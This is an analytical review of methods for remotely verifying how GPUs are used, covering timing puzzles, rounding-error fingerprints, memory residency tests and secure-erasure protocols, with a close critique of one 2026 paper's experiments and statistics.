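Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut, because they can use the factors to work out that the powers of 4 modulo 77 repeat every 15 steps. The exponent 2^6 = 64 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, so the answer is the remainder when 4^4 = 256 is divided by 77, which is 25. When N is the product of two large secret primes, finding the factors is infeasible.

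The operator must therefore not choose N. If the verifier chooses N and keeps its factors secret, the verifier can use the shortcut to find the right answer with little computation. Dwork and Naor included similar shortcuts in two of their email functions so that an authority could let approved bulk mail through.

A verifier without the factors can check a short proof instead. Hashing the inputs and the answer gives a prime number q, say 3 in this small example. Dividing the exponent by q gives 64 = 21 × 3 + 1. The GPU sends 4^21 mod 77, which is 15, as its proof. The verifier raises 15 to the power 3, multiplies by 4^1 for the remainder, and gets 13,500, which leaves 25 on division by 77 and so matches the answer. The proof saves the verifier no work on a chain of six squarings, but on a chain of about a million, a length Monfared and colleagues used in their tests, it replaces the squarings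 with a few short calculations.

A single chain would occupy only a tiny part of a GPU, so the test ran up to 256 at once, each from its own starting number, and its design includes a way to check all the proofs together. The number of steps is fixed, so solve times vary much less than in a random search. One chain cannot be split between machines, but an operator could give half of the 256 chains to another machine. The squarings also run on the GPU's general-purpose cores, which do little of the arithmetic in AI work.

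### Matrix multiplication on the tensor cores

The matrix puzzle brings the tensor cores into the test. It is again a random search, but each attempt requires a large matrix multiplication:

1. The GPU expands a seed from the verifier into two matrices of random-looking numbers, A and B.
2. It multiplies them to get C.
3. It hashes C together with the seed. If the hash is below the target, it sends C and the number of the attempt to the verifier.
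4. Otherwise it hashes the seed to get a new one and starts again.

At difficulty d, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^d. Monfared and colleagues used square matrices with 32,768 rows on an H100. Multiplying two of these requires about 7 × 10^13 operations, which take at least 0.07 seconds at the chip's peak 16-bit speed. At d = 10, the GPU would need 1,024 attempts on average, which would take at least 72 seconds.

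The verifier could check C by repeating the multiplication, but an algorithm that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 is much cheaper. It multiplies both sides of the claim C = A × B by a random column of zeros and ones, r, and compares the results. A small example shows how it works:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8]

The semicolon separates the rows. The correct product is [19 22; 43 50]. Suppose the operator sends [19 22; 43 51] instead.

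If the verifier draws r = (1, 1), it computes B × r = (11, 15) and then A × (11, 15) = (41, 93). The operator's matrix times r gives (41, 94), so the verifier rejects the matrix. If the verifier draws r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and it misses the error, because the zero removes the column containing the error. Two of the four possible draws, (1, 1) and (0, 1), expose the error.

A wrong product has at least a one-in-two chance of failing a single check. Each check uses a new draw, so the chance of a wrong product passing all k checks is at most 1/2^k. Monfared and colleagues used five checks, which limits that chance to 1/32, or about 3%. Twenty checks would reduce it to less than one in a million. The verifier must draw r after receiving C, or the operator could tailor its errors to the draw.

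The 3% is less worrying in practice because it applies to errors confined to a single column, like the one above, and an operator who skipped one column out of 32,768 would save almost no work. An operator who skipped half the columns and filled them with arbitrary numbers would have almost no chance of passing even one check.

Each check multiplies a matrix by a column three times. For matrices of this size, five checks need about 3 × 10^10 operations, about 2,200 times fewer than the multiplication itself. Sending the answer is a larger burden, because C has more than a billion entries, or 4.3 GB at four bytes each. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would take over three seconds to carry it. The verifier could choose smaller matrices, or leave the transfer out of the measured time if the operator first commits to C by sending its hash.

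Rounding can also make the two sides of the check differ slightly even when the GPU has done everything right, because tensor cores usually work with rounded numbers. Monfared and colleagues suggest either accepting small differences or using exact arithmetic modulo a large prime. Exact arithmetic looks safer, because if the verifier accepts many slightly different versions of C, each with its own hash, the operator might get several tries at the target from one multiplication.

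The ordinary method of matrix multiplication isn't the fastest one either. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two blocks with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method once to large matrices could save up to an eighth of the work, although extra additions and memory traffic reduce the gain. Freivalds' algorithm checks only that the product is right, so the deadline has to allow for faster methods.

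### Which machine answered?

Monfared and colleagues try to identify the model of GPU from its rounding errors. The result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might have to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,000, because each addition of 4 rounds back down. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. GPU models have different hardware and software routines that order and combine such operations differently, so each model leaves a characteristic pattern of small deviations.

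To obtain this fingerprint, the GPU runs a fixed series of neural-network layers on a standard input, with the data arranged in several ways. It collects the deviations and hashes them into a short identifier. The design then uses this identifier to scramble the data in the memory test, so a different model of GPU should produce a wrong or late answer.

The fingerprint distinguishes an H100 from an A100, but not one H100 from another. Monfared and colleagues accept this limit, and their threat model allows an operator to pass the task to an identical GPU. The limit is serious for compute accounting, because a company with 1,000 declared H100s and 100 undeclared ones could use the undeclared chips to answer challenges while the declared ones did something else. The verifier would learn only that some H100 had enough free capacity.

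Because the layers and the input are fixed, an operator could in principle record the identifier on a genuine H100 and supply it to a different machine. Monfared and colleagues do not claim that the method binds the work securely to the hardware. The verifier could change the input every time, but would then need its own GPU of the same model to know what to expect. An update to NVIDIA's software could also alter the pattern and make an honest operator fail the test.

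The paper gives conflicting ratings of how well the matrix puzzle resists outsourcing. It rates the resistance "medium" in its comparison table, below the "high" rating for the hash puzzle, but "very high" in the text. The reason given in the text is that ordinary processors, special-purpose chips and remote clouds cannot efficiently match a tensor core's speed at multiplying matrices.

"Medium" is easier to defend because remote clouds rent out GPUs with tensor cores, and Google's TPUs are special-purpose chips built to multiply matrices. The puzzle is also easy to forward because the seed is tiny. If a search takes 72 seconds on average, an extra 50 milliseconds to reach another data centre adds less than 0.1%, which the random variation in solve times would hide. Only returning the large matrix C would noticeably slow a remote helper, and a helper in the same building could send it over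 a fast local network.

### When does the operator pass?

For the compute puzzles, Monfared and colleagues judge the operator by its mean solve time. The verifier chooses a minimum rate of solutions, λ_min, and sends a series of challenges. It subtracts a fixed allowance for network delay from each response time and averages the results. The operator passes if this mean is at most 1/λ_min.

This rule is too strict for the two random-search puzzles. A GPU that works at exactly the minimum rate has an expected time of 1/λ_min, so its average is above the limit almost as often as below it. Over 100 rounds it fails 49% of the time, and the figure gets closer to 50% with more rounds.

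An appendix to the same paper contains a better rule, which allows for luck. It sets the limit on the total time of n rounds at

χ²(2n, 1 − α) ÷ (2 × λ_min) + n × t₀

where α is the acceptable chance of failing a GPU that just meets the minimum, t₀ is the network allowance per round, and χ² is a value from a standard statistical table. With 100 rounds and α = 5%, this puts the limit on the mean at 1.17/λ_min, plus the network allowance. The table compares the two rules over 100 rounds. The percentages are our calculation from the exponential distribution, not measurements.

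| GPU's true rate, as a share of the minimum | Fails with a limit of 1/λ_min | Fails with a limit of 1.17/λ_min |
|---|---|---|
| 110% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 49% | 5% |
| 90% | 84% | 29% |
| 80% | 98% | 73% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 97% |

The higher limit still catches nearly every GPU that works on the puzzle at only 70% of the required rate, but it is much less sensitive to small diversions. An operator who withheld a tenth of each chip's capacity would pass 71% of the time, and across 20,000 chips that would add up to the capacity of 2,000 chips.

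More rounds would help, but they take time. By our calculation, a verifier would need about 1,000 rounds to catch the 90% GPU 95% of the time while failing only 5% of GPUs that just meet the minimum. At 72 seconds per matrix puzzle, that would take 20 hours, during which the GPU can do little else. With just 20 rounds, roughly the fewest that Monfared and colleagues recommend, the limit rises to 1.39/λ_min, and even the 70% GPU fails only about half the time.

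Another weakness of the simple rule is that it leaves rounds with invalid answers out of the average. An operator could send an invalid answer whenever a search ran past the limit, and only the quick rounds would count. A GPU working at half the minimum rate would have to do this in about 61% of its rounds, but the mean of the rest would always pass. The verifier should therefore treat an invalid or missing answer as a failure, or at least limit how many it tolerates.

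The appendix also describes a test that avoids this problem. The verifier keeps sending puzzles for a fixed period and counts the correct solutions, so a spoiled round only lowers the count. Monfared and colleagues recommend a period long enough for at least ten solutions at the minimum rate.

The chain of squarings does not require these statistics in the same way, because its solve times vary so little. The verifier could follow SAGE, time the chain many times on an idle GPU of the same model, and set the limit a few standard deviations above the average. Monfared and colleagues leave such hardware-specific limits to future work and do not report how often their tests would fail an honest operator or pass a dishonest one.

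## What do response times reveal about how busy a GPU is?

Response times are useful to a verifier only if other work on the GPU changes them noticeably. Monfared and colleagues tested for this effect by timing each of their three compute puzzles on a GPU running only the puzzle and on a GPU also running a language model.

The hash search and the chain of squarings ran on a T4, a small data-centre GPU that NVIDIA released in 2018, and the matrix puzzle ran on an H100. The language models were TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Meta's Llama 2. All of them were generating text rather than being trained.

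| Puzzle and GPU | Model running alongside (memory used) | Mean time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search, T4 | None | 19.0 s | |
| | TinyLlama (2 GB) | 33.3 s | 75% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B (9 GB) | 51.6 s | 172% |
| Chain of squarings, T4 | None | 5.13 s | |
| | Llama 2 (12 GB) | 6.04 s | 18% |
| | TinyLlama (2 GB) | 6.87 s | 34% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B (9 GB) | 9.25 s | 80% |
| Matrix puzzle, H100 | None | 2.26 s | |
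| | TinyLlama (2 GB) | 3.00 s | 33% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B (9 GB) | 3.80 s | 68% |
| | Qwen2.5-72B (48 GB) | 4.69 s | 107% |

Every model slowed every puzzle it ran beside, and most of the slowdowns were large. The time a verifier would need to detect them depends on how much a puzzle's response times vary when it runs alone.

### The hash search on a T4

Each mean for the hash search comes from 300 solved puzzles, with one attempt in 8,192 succeeding on average. Chance would typically move such a mean by about 6%, so it cannot explain a 75% increase. The times without a model were also stable. In a separate run of 1,000 puzzles, the mean was 18.8 seconds and the median was 13.2, close to the 13.0 predicted by an exponential distribution with that mean.

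A single answer is much less informative. Suppose the verifier sets its limit at 57 seconds, which an otherwise idle T4 would exceed 5% of the time. Under the exponential distribution, a T4 also running TinyLlama would exceed it only 18% of the time, and one also running Qwen2.5-7B 33% of the time. With 20 puzzles and the appendix's more careful rule, the chance of detection rises to about 82% for TinyLlama and over 99% for Qwen2.5-7B. But 20 puzzles take more than six minutes even on an otherwise idle T4.

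### The chain of squarings on a T4

The chain of squarings needs far fewer repetitions. With 256 parallel chains of about a million steps each, a T4 averaged 5.216 seconds per run over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds. Doubling the number of steps almost exactly doubled the time. Of the three models tested against this puzzle, Llama 2 caused the smallest delay, but even that was 0.9 seconds, or about 50 standard deviations, so one answer would be enough to detect it.

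However, in the contention experiment, which also had 100 runs per condition, the mean without a model was 5.134 seconds. The difference is only 0.08 seconds, but that is more than four standard deviations. The paper gives the number of chains in this experiment as 256 in the text but 128 in the figure's caption.

If the text is right, times for the same test on the same type of GPU differed between sessions by more than their normal variation. A verifier who had set the limit at 5.19 seconds, three standard deviations above the faster session's mean, would then have failed the average run in the slower session, even though the GPU was doing no other work.

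If the caption is right, going from 128 chains to 256 would have added less than 2% to the time, so 128 chains must have left about half of the T4's capacity for this puzzle unused. Other work could use some of that capacity without delaying the answer. Monfared and colleagues varied the number of chains from 16 to 4,096 and found that throughput levels off once the GPU is full. A verifier would have to find where throughput levels off for each GPU model and use at least that many chains.

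### The matrix puzzle on an H100

The matrix puzzle matters most for AI work, because it uses the tensor cores. Its results are also the hardest to interpret.

With matrices of 32,768 rows and a one-in-1,024 chance of success per attempt, an average search should take an H100 at least 72 seconds. In the first experiment, 100 searches averaged 1.32 seconds each, enough time for the chip to finish at most 18 multiplications of that size. The program that Monfared and colleagues timed must have differed from the puzzle they describe, perhaps by hashing many pieces of each product separately.

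The contention experiment used nominally the same settings, but its mean response time without a model running was 2.26 seconds, 71% longer than 1.32 seconds. A verifier who took 1.32 seconds as normal would conclude that an otherwise unused H100 was about as busy as one running Qwen2.5-7B. The plotted times range from roughly 2 to 5 seconds, whereas times from a random search with the same averages would range from almost zero to well over 10 seconds, so the plot probably shows times for a fixed amount of multiplication.

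The comparison within the contention experiment may still be sound if all four conditions used the same program. In that case, running a language model does delay matrix multiplication, and larger models delay it more. But a verifier who used the published settings couldn't expect to get the published times.

### Does each puzzle measure a different part of the chip?

Each puzzle should be most sensitive to work that uses the same part of the chip. The hash puzzle and a language model generating text both compete for access to the GPU's memory. Squaring large integers keeps the general-purpose cores busy but needs little memory traffic, and multiplying matrices occupies the tensor cores.

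The best evidence for this is Llama 2, which used more memory than any other model on the T4 but slowed the chain of squarings least. Monfared and colleagues explain that, depending on the software, some models run mainly on the tensor cores and others use the general-purpose cores more. Llama 2 ran with ordinary 16-bit weights, which suit the tensor cores. Compressed models also have to unpack their weights on the general-purpose cores, which may be why a much smaller model caused a longer delay.

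However, the experiments cannot separate this effect from a simpler one. By default, separate programs on an NVIDIA GPU take turns, so a puzzle can slow down even if the other program never uses the same part of the chip. Telling the two effects apart would require running all three puzzles on one GPU against artificial loads that each use only one part.

The experiments also lack a run with a model loaded into memory but answering no questions. An idle model still takes up memory that the hash puzzle could use for more simultaneous attempts, so it might cause some of the delay. Without that run, a verifier can't be sure that a slow hash search means the GPU was busy.

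### What the puzzles cost

Monfared and colleagues measured the overhead of testing during 10-minute runs, in each of which one of five language models ran continuously. They compared average power, memory use and tokens per second with a baseline in which no puzzle ran.

All three compute puzzles kept the cores busy for the whole period, which raised power draw by an amount the paper calls "non-trivial". They also used significant memory and noticeably reduced the number of tokens the model produced. The paper charts these results but gives no percentages in the text.

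The puzzle's two matrices of 32,768 rows in 16-bit numbers, plus their product in 32-bit numbers, occupy 8.6 GB of memory, about a tenth of an H100's 80 GB. If a language model already nearly fills the GPU's memory, the operator might have to compress the model or move part of it to slower memory.

The method necessarily reduces throughput, because a verifier can detect other work only if the puzzle competes with it. Testing less often reduces the loss. One chain of squarings every 10 minutes would occupy a T4 for 5.2 seconds, or 0.9% of the time. Twenty hash searches would occupy it for 63% of the same period, so the hash puzzle is a poor choice for frequent checks on a working GPU.

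Response times could also reveal something about what a customer is running, because different models cause different delays. To protect privacy, Monfared and colleagues suggest random delays or added noise, but these would also obscure the signal that the verifier needs.

### What a prompt answer shows

Suppose the fastest program takes 5.2 seconds to finish the chain of squarings on a particular GPU, and a correct answer arrives after 5.3 seconds. Other work can have used at most about 2% of the capacity the puzzle needed during those 5.3 seconds. A prompt answer therefore puts an upper limit on hidden use if the puzzle fills the chip and no other machine helped.

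The limit applies only to the part of the chip that the puzzle tests. It also applies only during the test, so a verifier has to test repeatedly and at random times. If undeclared work occupied a GPU for 10% of the month and continued during tests, the chance that 30 random tests would all miss it is 0.9^30, or about 4%. But an operator who paused that work for a few seconds whenever a test arrived would pass all 30, and the results would show only that the operator could free the chip on demand.

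Continuous testing closes that gap but uses up the GPU's capacity, so it could suit chips that are supposed to be switched off or idle, for example under a treaty. A GPU that solves puzzles at nearly its full rate all month has little capacity left for anything else. The electricity bill would be substantial, because 20,000 GPUs at 700 watts each would draw 14 megawatts.

Quick answers to challenges cannot show that a GPU did useful work, because a GPU that sits idle between challenges will answer all of them on time. If a company says that its GPUs are fully occupied with a declared training run, they should be slow to answer, so a series of quick answers suggests that the run is smaller than declared or is happening elsewhere.

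### What a late answer shows

A late answer is harder to interpret. A simple model, which is not from the paper, assumes that the puzzle and the other work divide one resource between them and that nothing goes to waste:

share taken by other work = 1 − (time alone ÷ time observed)

If a puzzle takes 2.0 seconds alone and 2.8 seconds in the test, the other work used about 29% of the shared resource (1 − 2.0/2.8).

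Applying this to the table gives 15% for Llama 2 with the chain of squarings. For Qwen2.5-7B on the T4, it gives 44% with the chain of squarings and 63% with the hash search. The model and GPU are the same in both cases, so neither figure measures how busy the GPU was as a whole.

Running the puzzle also changes the utilisation it is meant to measure. If a program that would use the whole chip on its own takes equal turns with the puzzle, the puzzle takes twice as long and the formula gives 50%. The program returns to 100% as soon as the test ends. The formula gives 52% for Qwen2.5-72B on the H100, which is about what one would expect from a program that ran continuously. Switching between programs may also waste some time, which would make the other work look larger than it was.

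Treating the result as FLOP utilisation would be a worse mistake. The H100's matrix puzzle gives a figure of 25% for TinyLlama. The paper does not report how many users the model served at once, but with a single user, an H100 can perform only about 0.3% of its peak arithmetic while generating text. In that case, a verifier who converted the 25% directly into operations would overestimate the work about eightyfold. A delay is more like time utilisation, which can be high even when the GPU does little arithmetic.

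Other work may also have nothing to do with the delay:

- **A lowered clock.** If a power limit or poor cooling reduced the core clock from 1,800 to about 1,290 MHz, a puzzle that depends on the cores would take 2.8 seconds instead of 2.0.
- **Network delay.** An ordinary delay of 50 milliseconds matters little for a puzzle that takes seconds, but a congested connection could add much more.
- **A weaker chip.** The operator may have used an older model, or assigned the puzzle to one part of a GPU that it had divided between customers.

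Sending different puzzles to the same GPU could help distinguish these causes. A lowered core clock should slow the chain of squarings and the matrix puzzle by about the same factor, while a language model running alongside them will probably slow one more than the other. The verifier could also repeat the test later, since a delay caused by congestion will pass, unlike one caused by a weaker chip. These checks are plausible, but Monfared and colleagues did not try them.

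### How far the experiments go

The experiments show that a language model can delay a puzzle on the same GPU, but not how well a remote verifier could use that delay. For all three puzzles, software on the machine under test recorded how long the GPU took. A verifier that trusts neither the host nor the GPU would have to use its own clock, and its measurements would include network delay.

Monfared and colleagues left thresholds and error rates to future work. They also did not calibrate the delays by running loads of known size, such as 10%, 20% and 50% of the chip's capacity. Each puzzle's contention results come from only one GPU model, and they don't show how much two H100s differ.

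The choice of workloads is another important gap. Governments that regulate compute are often most concerned about large training runs, which spread over thousands of GPUs and pause periodically to exchange data. A puzzle that arrived during a pause might run on idle cores, but at other times it might delay its GPU and every other GPU waiting for that one's results. A delay of a few seconds on one GPU could therefore waste much more GPU time across a large cluster.

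The paper's conclusion claims that other work changes solve times detectably "even under optimized schedules", but the paper reports no experiment in which an operator tried to mislead the verifier, for example by arranging the work to avoid detection. Its discussion says that any future protocol would have to account for operators who adapt.

Monfared and colleagues respond to such objections that they offer indicators and do not claim proof. That is reasonable if a late response only prompts a second test or a request for records, because a false alarm then does little harm. It is less convincing if a regulator wants to estimate how many operations a GPU performed, because the regulator would need to know how response times relate to the number of operations. The paper appeared in February 2026, and no independent group seems to have repeated its timing experiments since.

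## What can a memory test show about what a GPU is holding?

The residency test, the fourth that Monfared and colleagues built, competes with other work for the GPU's memory instead of its processing time. It checks whether data that the verifier placed in that memory are still there. A model needs its weights in GPU memory to run at full speed, so when the verifier's data fill most of that memory, the operator has little room for a large model.

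### How the residency test works

1. The verifier fills part of the GPU's memory with random data. Random data are incompressible, which means that no shorter file can reproduce them, so the operator cannot save space by storing a summary.
2. After a random wait of up to two minutes, the verifier sends a batch of nonces.
3. For each nonce, the GPU runs Argon2id, a variant of the hash function used in the hash search. A keyed mode mixes the test data into the calculation. Each step determines which data the next step needs, so the GPU cannot fetch them in advance.
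4. The GPU combines the results into one short hash and returns it. The verifier checks the hash and the response time, then draws a new random wait.

An operator who has moved the test data to the host computer's memory can still produce the right hash. But the GPU then has to read the data over the slower link to the host. The extra time is roughly

delay ≈ size of the moved data ÷ speed of the link

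To check the hash, the verifier also has to know the test data. It could keep a full copy, or generate the data from a secret key and store only the key. Each GPU needs different data, or one GPU could compute the hash for the others.

### Results on an H100

Monfared and colleagues placed 60 GB of test data either in an H100's memory or in the host's memory, and took 550 measurements. Response times for the two locations differed by more than 350 milliseconds, with no overlap. A single response was therefore enough to tell them apart, whereas the hash search needs many rounds. The difference is also far larger than the 2 milliseconds SAGE allowed, so ordinary network delay matters much less.

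The gap is smaller than the formula predicts. Reading 60 GB takes 0.02 seconds from the H100's own memory and 0.94 seconds over a link that carries 64 GB per second, a difference of about 0.92 seconds. A slower link would not explain the discrepancy, because it would widen the gap.

One possible explanation is that the hash reads only part of the data; the link can carry about 22 GB in 350 milliseconds. Another is that the hash calculation itself is slow. If it took 0.6 seconds even with the data in place, the GPU could do much of it while data arrived over the link, and only the remaining third of a second would show up as delay. The paper's main text gives neither the link speed nor the amount of data read in each test, so it does not settle the question.

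The answer matters when an operator moves only some of the data. If every test reads all 60 GB, moving 6 GB should add about 0.09 seconds. If the calculation hides part of the transfer, moving 6 GB might add no visible delay. The experiment compared only the cases where all the data was in one place or the other.

Monfared and colleagues also ran the test alongside language models of different sizes. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, caused a visibly longer delay than the smaller ones. It had occupied 48 GB in the matrix experiment. Adding 60 GB of test data brings the total to 108 GB, so at least 28 GB could not fit on an 80 GB chip. In this run, part of the test data moved to the host.

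An operator could instead keep the test data in place and move part of the model to the host's memory. The test would find nothing wrong, but the model would run slowly. Generating one token requires reading all 48 GB of weights, which takes 16 milliseconds from the GPU's own memory but about 444 milliseconds, or 28 times as long, if 28 GB of them are on the host. Monfared and colleagues describe this loss of speed as a built-in deterrent. The deterrent is weaker for an operator who serves many users at once, because the users share each reading of the weights.

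Two further conditions made the test more realistic. In remote runs, the challenges and responses crossed Google's cloud network. In "pre-touched" runs, a program had accessed the test data before the timed reading, which shortened the response. The paper reports that resident and moved data remained clearly distinguishable, but its text gives no figures for either condition.

All these experiments moved the data to the host's memory, but an operator could also move the data to other GPUs in the same server. The H100's direct connections to those GPUs carry up to 450 GB per second in each direction. At that speed, moving 60 GB takes 0.13 seconds, about a seventh of the time over the host link. As with the compute puzzles, an undeclared H100 could also take the test in place of the declared one, although the operator would then have to use most of the undeclared chip's memory for the test.

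### How often must the verifier test?

The operator might remove the data between tests, use the memory, and put the data back. Copying 60 GB over the host link takes about a second each way, so preventing this depends on the operator not knowing when the next test will come.

Monfared and colleagues draw each wait at random from 0 to 120 seconds, with every length equally likely. Tests are then 60 seconds apart on average. If an operator uses the memory for L seconds, up to 120, and starts at a moment unrelated to the schedule, the chance that at least one test arrives during that time is

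1 − (1 − L/120)²

For 30 seconds, this is 1 − 0.75², or 44%. However, the operator sees each test arrive and could start just after it, which lowers the chance to L/120, or 25% for 30 seconds. The table also shows a schedule with the same average spacing but exponentially distributed waits. We calculated the percentages.

| Time the memory is in other use | Uniform waits, unrelated start | Uniform waits, start just after a test | Exponential waits, any start |
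|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| 30 s | 44% | 25% | 39% |
| 60 s | 75% | 50% | 63% |
| 120 s | 100% | 100% | 86% |

Exponential waits between tests help against an operator who starts just after a test, because the time since the last test doesn't help the operator predict the next one. The paper nonetheless finds "no practical advantage" in them. Uniform waits have the advantage of never exceeding two minutes. A verifier could get most of both benefits by capping exponential waits.

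Either schedule soon catches repeated use. An operator who takes the memory for 30 seconds after each of ten tests has a 94% chance of being late at least once, even with uniform waits. A job that needs the memory for hours has almost no chance of avoiding every test.

False alarms are a bigger worry when each chip is tested every minute, or 1,440 times a day. Even if all 550 measurements had been of resident data and none had been late, the results would still be consistent with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which could mean seven or eight false alarms per chip per day. The true rate may be far lower, but Monfared and colleagues did not measure it, and a verifier would need many thousands of measurements on permitted work to do so.

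### What the test costs, and which claims it suits

In the 10-minute overhead runs, the residency test had a negligible effect on power draw and on the number of tokens the language models produced. The GPU does a short burst of work when a test arrives and is otherwise free.

With 60 GB of test data in place, an honest user has only 20 GB of an 80 GB chip left, so the finding of negligible slowdown can hold only for models that fit in that space. Few customers would pay for an H100 and accept using only a quarter of its memory, which makes the test a poor way to monitor GPUs in normal commercial use.

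A verifier could use less test data, but that would leave more memory free for undeclared work. The next table gives the largest model whose weights would fit in that free memory. These are upper limits, since a running model also needs working memory.

| Test data on each 80 GB chip | Space left | Largest model, 16-bit weights | Largest model, 4-bit weights | Largest model across eight chips, 16-bit weights |
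|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 GB | 40 GB | 20 billion parameters | 80 billion | 160 billion |
| 60 GB | 20 GB | 10 billion | 40 billion | 80 billion |
| 75 GB | 5 GB | 2.5 billion | 10 billion | 20 billion |

A memory test works well for checking that a single chip holds no large model, as long as the verifier allows for compressed weights. Checking this for a whole server is harder because operators routinely split models between GPUs. Eight chips with 20 GB free on each could together hold Qwen2.5-72B without any compression. To rule out large models across a whole cluster, the verifier would have to fill nearly all the memory of every chip.

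That is acceptable if the chips are supposed to be idle, because nobody else needs the memory. The residency test also uses less electricity than continuous compute puzzles, because the chips can sit idle between challenges.

Still, a full memory does not prove that a chip is idle. A small program that needs only a few gigabytes could keep the cores busy all day without disturbing the test data. A verifier could check for this by occasionally adding a compute puzzle. The test also does not help verify claims about how much work a chip did, because the same 20 GB could hold a model that runs constantly or one that nobody uses.

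A failed test is also ambiguous. Restarting a GPU normally clears its memory, so an honest operator would fail the test after a crash or an update until the verifier reloaded the data. The test shows that the data are no longer in place, but the verifier needs other evidence to find out why.

### Proofs of secure erasure

The residency test leaves some memory free so that other work can continue, whereas a proof of secure erasure fills all of the device's memory to show that its previous contents are gone.

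In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, Perito and Tsudik (2010) developed the idea for small devices, such as wireless sensors, that might contain malicious code. In the simplest version, the verifier sends as many random bits as the device has writable memory, and the device sends them all back. If the returned bits are correct, the device had no room to keep anything else, however sophisticated the malicious code is.

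Sending everything back is slow, so a second version returns only a short keyed hash. An ordinary hash would not work, because the device could update it as the data arrived and discard the data, leaving the malicious code in place. Perito and Tsudik prevent this by using the last part of the random data as the key. The device cannot start the calculation until that part arrives, so it has to store the rest.

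The device can also save time by hashing only a random sample of blocks. In their example, a sensor's memory has 5,120 blocks, and malicious code occupies 51 of them. A sample of 512 blocks would miss all 51 about 0.6% of the time. (The paper prints 0.06%, but its own formula gives the higher figure.)

On a real sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random data by radio took about 59 seconds, and computing the keyed hash took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the function. The proof works regardless of these times, provided the device gets no outside help. A helper could store the random data and compute the answer, so Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the device's radio if necessary. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes the absence of outside help as a common assumption in this field.

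Assuming that the device can't get outside help during the test is a poor assumption for a GPU in a data centre, which has fast connections to many other machines. Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, assume only that any helper is farther from the verifier than the device is. After filling the memory, the verifier asks for one random block at a time and sets a deadline for each. A device that has to get the block from a distant helper misses the deadline.

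Bursuc and colleagues proved two such protocols secure. The first sends random data as large as the memory, as in 2010. The second sends only a short seed, from which the device computes the data that fill its memory. This avoids a long transfer, but a device could now cheat by discarding some of the data and recomputing them on request. The protocol therefore generates the data so that recomputing a missing piece takes longer than the deadline allows.

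These memory-erasure protocols were designed for small devices. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) made the first experimental comparison of them in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*. They found the existing protocols feasible, although slow devices may need several seconds. No protocol was best in every setting, and network speed mattered more than earlier theoretical work had suggested.

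### Wiping a GPU server

Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun to apply the second protocol to AI hardware. *Memory Wipes*, a post for the company by samdorey, reports experiments on a server with NVIDIA H200 GPUs, a version of the H100 with more memory.

The server fills its memory with 32-byte labels. Each label is a hash of its own position and certain earlier labels, so recomputing a discarded label means first recomputing many others. The verifier then asks for labels at random positions and allows 1 millisecond for each answer. Recomputing any label that the verifier might request takes at least 65,536 hashes, but the server's main processor can compute only about 40,900 in 1 millisecond, so it would miss the deadline if it had discarded the label.

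This protection requires a lot of extra computation. To fill 130 GiB (about 140 GB) with one such structure, the processor would have to compute over 2,000 labels for every one it kept, which would take about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into many small structures makes the wipe much faster while keeping the work needed for recomputation above the limit. Based on the H200 measurements, samdorey estimates that the wipe would take 43 minutes on one server tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system. The post corrects an earlier version whose calculation left out part of the security requirement.

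Those 43 minutes cover only the GPUs' memory and the host's main memory. Disks are much slower. A 1 TB drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second averaged only about 160 MiB per second over a full wipe. For a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage, samdorey expects the wipe to take over 24 hours. Wiping only the memory every day would take up 3% of a server's time, but including the disks would leave no time for work. Writing to several disks in parallel might shorten the wipe.

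The wipe always leaves some memory intact, because the server needs an operating system and drivers to carry it out. samdorey expects to keep this below 1 GiB. That is too small to hold a large model, though the unwiped memory of many servers could add up.

The verifier also has to wipe connected machines at the same time, or the operator could move data from one to another and back. The 1-millisecond limit stops a server from recomputing the labels, but not from fetching them from a neighbouring server, which takes one or two microseconds over a fast network. Preventing that requires finer timing or unplugging the cables.

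A successful wipe does not show what the GPUs did beforehand. It is useful because a long training run has to keep its weights somewhere. If every machine within reach is wiped, the operator of an undeclared run has to start again or send the weights out of the building, where other monitoring might detect them.

### Memory pinging

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) is a draft design for verifying agreements between rival states. The design relies mainly on recording network traffic, and includes wiping and a lighter memory test, memory pinging, as optional additions. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

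A ping requests a small, unpredictable part of the data the operator claims to hold. This data can be something the operator needs anyway, such as the weights of a declared model, so an honest user does not have to give up 60 GB of memory to random data. To keep the data private, the verifier would receive only hashes of the answers, and secure equipment inside the operator's facility could check a sample of them later.

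A ping gives a much smaller timing signal than the residency test because it reads very little data. The residency test reads so much that the delay grows to hundreds of milliseconds, which a verifier can measure over an ordinary network. Cankaya puts a read from local memory at roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds and a request to another server at 1 to 2 microseconds. On a carefully tuned connection, timing noise might be in the tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, so the signal would be about ten times the noise. An extra network switch or ordinary software in the path could easily hide the signal.

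Cankaya therefore groups memory into "response-time domains", sets of locations that a given probe cannot tell apart by their delay. A probe beside a server might distinguish that server's memory from the next server's, while a probe farther away might show only that the data are somewhere in the same cluster. Finer resolution costs more, and the equipment needed could range from a small change to the verifier's network recorders to a separate probe for every server.

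A correct and prompt response to a ping shows that the declared model is present, but another model could be in memory beside it. The operator might also remove the declared data and reload it shortly before a ping. Cankaya notes that filling the whole capacity would close this gap, but this would take up the memory or cause the downtime that pinging was meant to avoid.

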